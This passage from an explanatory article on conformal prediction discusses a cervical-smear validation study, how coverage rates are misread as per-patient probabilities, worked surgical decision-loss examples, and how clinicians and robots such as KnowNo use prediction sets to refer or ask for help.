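Extra labels in a prediction set can mislead a clinician even when the set includes the correct one. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) compared prediction sets with the opinions of four experts on 438 small images from cervical smears, collected at a rural hospital in Kenya. The four classes were normal, low-grade changes, high-grade changes and artefact. The table shows the range across three models at a 95% coverage target.

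| Score | Sets containing the experts' majority label | Average set size | Labels in the set that at least one expert chose | Experts' labels that the set included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the label's probability | 89–93% | 1.6–1.9 | 77–82% | 68–72% |
| Sum of probabilities down the ranking | 94–96% | 2.1–2.3 | 68–73% | 75–77% |
| The same sum, with a penalty for long sets | 97–98% | 2.2–2.5 | 63–69% | 78–79% |

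The sets matched the experts' labels exactly for only about a third of the images, averaged over methods and targets. On average, 18% to 37% of the labels in a set were ones no expert had chosen, depending on the score and model. Hagos and colleagues warn that when a set includes the right label, clinicians may take the others seriously too.

The warning is useful, but conformal prediction's guarantee concerns one true label, not the opinions of a panel. A label that none of the four experts chose may still be possible. The experts also agreed only modestly with each other (kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so four other experts might well have produced a different list.

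The basic score's failure to reach 95% is a separate problem. One possible cause is that high-grade changes were more common in the test images (8.9%) than in the calibration images (3.6%). The study did not test whether the sets changed any clinician's decision.

### What the coverage rate means for one patient

Participants in the emotions task saw the words "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the labels in the set. The 92% was the coverage over all comments, but the sentence reads as a statement about the comment on the screen.

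Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, finds the same confusion in medical papers. In a 2024 blog post, *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, she objects to describing conformal prediction as a source of personalised uncertainty. Each set depends on the patient's own scan, but the guarantee is an average over patients, and exact coverage for every patient is impossible without further assumptions.

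*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the mistake affects a judgement. Someone first assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to three possible answers, A, B and C. She then sees the prediction set {B, C}, from a method with 95% coverage. If she takes 95% as the probability that this set contains the right answer and divides it in proportion to her earlier probabilities, she arrives at 63% for B, 32% for C and 5% for A.

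The true probability of A could be much higher. Suppose one patient in ten gets the set {B, C}, and A is the right answer for 20% of those patients. These misses affect only 2% of all patients, so overall coverage can still be 95%.

Hullman cautions critics against rejecting all conformal methods because the simplest one has limits, since group-wise methods can guarantee average coverage among similar patients. Even then, the coverage rate is not the probability that a particular patient's prediction set contains the correct answer.

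A better display could also help. According to Hullman and colleagues, someone who relies on the set alone can do no better than a person who knows how often each answer was right when that set came up. A hospital could show this record, for example that A was the diagnosis for 10 of the last 50 local patients with the set {B, C}. With ten possible diagnoses, there are 1,023 non-empty sets, most of which would be too rare for a useful record, so the hospital might have to group sets by size instead. None of the three experiments compared ways of wording the coverage rate, so they do not show how much a clearer display would help.

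Hullman also describes people misreading the nonconformity score as a measure of how unusual a patient is. In the cervical study, when the researchers gave the three models images of bone marrow, the sets grew larger for only one of them. A clinician who took a small set as a sign of a familiar image would often have been wrong.

### From a set to a treatment

Suppose a patient has a lump that may be benign or cancerous, and the surgeon can operate now or repeat the scan in three months. We assign a loss of 20 to an unnecessary operation, 50 to a delay in treating cancer, and 0 to the right choice. The prediction sets have 90% coverage and include any diagnosis with a probability of at least 18%. We assume that the model's probabilities are calibrated, so 20% of patients given a 20% chance of cancer have it. The two patients below both have the prediction set {benign, cancer}.

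| Probability of cancer | Expected loss from operating | Expected loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | wait |
| 60% | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 0.6 × 50 = 30 | operate |

The sets are valid, but they are identical, so a surgeon who sees only the set cannot make the better choice for both patients.

A cautious surgeon might choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss over the diagnoses in the set. The loss is at most 20 for operating and 50 for waiting, so she would operate on both patients. Among 100 patients with a 20% chance of cancer, this rule leads to 80 unnecessary operations and a total loss of 1,600. Waiting would delay treatment for the 20 patients with cancer, for a total loss of 1,000.

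The worst-case rule makes sense when the surgeon has no reliable probabilities. Hullman and colleagues report a 2025 result by Kiyani and co-authors for a decision-maker who knows only the prediction set and its coverage rate. When α is at most one half, the rule gives her the lowest limit on loss that she can guarantee for a share 1−α of cases, whatever the distribution of the data. The guarantee holds because the set contains the truth with probability at least 1−α, and when it does, the loss is no larger than the worst case in the set. In the example, the surgeon can guarantee a loss of at most 20 for at least 90% of patients.

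This protection does not cover diagnoses outside the set. If delaying cancer treatment had a loss of 1,000, the surgeon should operate whenever the chance of cancer exceeds about 2%. A patient with a 10% chance would get the set {benign}, and under the worst-case rule, the surgeon would wait, at an expected loss of 100 instead of 18 for operating. A separate, stricter coverage target for cancer would reduce such misses, but the hospital would have to consider these losses when choosing it.

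Probabilities are also easier to combine with what the doctor learns from the patient. Suppose the model's predicted probability of cancer is 20%, and the patient mentions weight loss, which is not among the model's inputs. If weight loss is three times as common with cancer as with a benign lump, whatever the scan shows, the odds of cancer rise from 0.25 to 0.75. The probability is then 43%, so the surgeon should now operate. With only the set {benign, cancer}, she would have no starting odds to update.

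Calibrated probabilities are not always available. Neural networks are often overconfident, and Hullman and colleagues note that the amount of data needed to guarantee calibration grows exponentially with the number of classes. A calibrated probability is also an average over all patients who receive the same figure. Calibrated probabilities are most practical when the decision depends on one or two diagnoses.

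The prediction set is enough to decide what to do when the same action is best for every diagnosis in it. If a pneumonia patient's set contains two kinds of bacteria and one antibiotic treats both, the doctor gives that antibiotic whether the probabilities are 60% and 35% or the reverse. She still has to allow for the chance that the cause is not in the set.

Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described two further uses of sets: ruling out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, and identifying patients who should stay in hospital. For example, a doctor must rule out bleeding in the brain before giving a drug that dissolves clots. A set without "bleeding" supports ruling it out only if coverage is high among patients who have a bleed, which calls for a separate threshold for that diagnosis.

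### When the model asks a person for help

Cases that are hard for the model tend to be hard for people too. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people working without help were less accurate on items for which the model produced larger prediction sets. A hospital that assumes its clinicians will be as accurate on referred cases as on ordinary ones may therefore underestimate its overall error rate. For example, suppose the model answers 60% of cases with a 5% error rate and refers the rest to clinicians, who are wrong on 5% of ordinary cases. The hospital would expect an overall error rate of 5%, but if clinicians are wrong on 15% of the referred cases, the actual rate is 9%. The hospital should measure clinicians' accuracy on referred cases before it sets the referral threshold.

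Robotics researchers have used prediction sets to decide when a robot should ask for help. In 2023, Allen Ren and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind presented KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. The model lists several possible next steps and gives each a probability, and a conformal threshold determines which steps stay in the set. The robot acts if one step remains and otherwise asks a person to choose. If someone tells it to put "the bowl" in the microwave and the counter has a metal bowl and a plastic one, both options may stay in the set, so the robot asks which one they mean.

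For a task with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the correct step with the lowest model probability, much as the band for 24 hourly forecasts used each patient's largest error. The robot then completes at least a fraction 1−α of tasks on average, if new tasks resemble the calibration tasks and the person always answers correctly. As with single-label answers, the failure rate among tasks the robot handles alone can be higher than α.

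The guarantee also depends on people answering correctly. If the robot asks for help on 60% of tasks and the person chooses wrongly in a tenth of those, the guaranteed success rate falls from 95% to 89%. Frequent questions may also make people less careful. Introspective planning, which Kaiqu Liang, Zixu Zhang and Jaime Fernández Fisac introduced in 2024, is meant to reduce unnecessary questions. Before the model scores the options, it retrieves examples of sound reasoning about similar instructions, which help it distinguish ambiguous requests from clear ones. Conformal calibration then sets the threshold as before.
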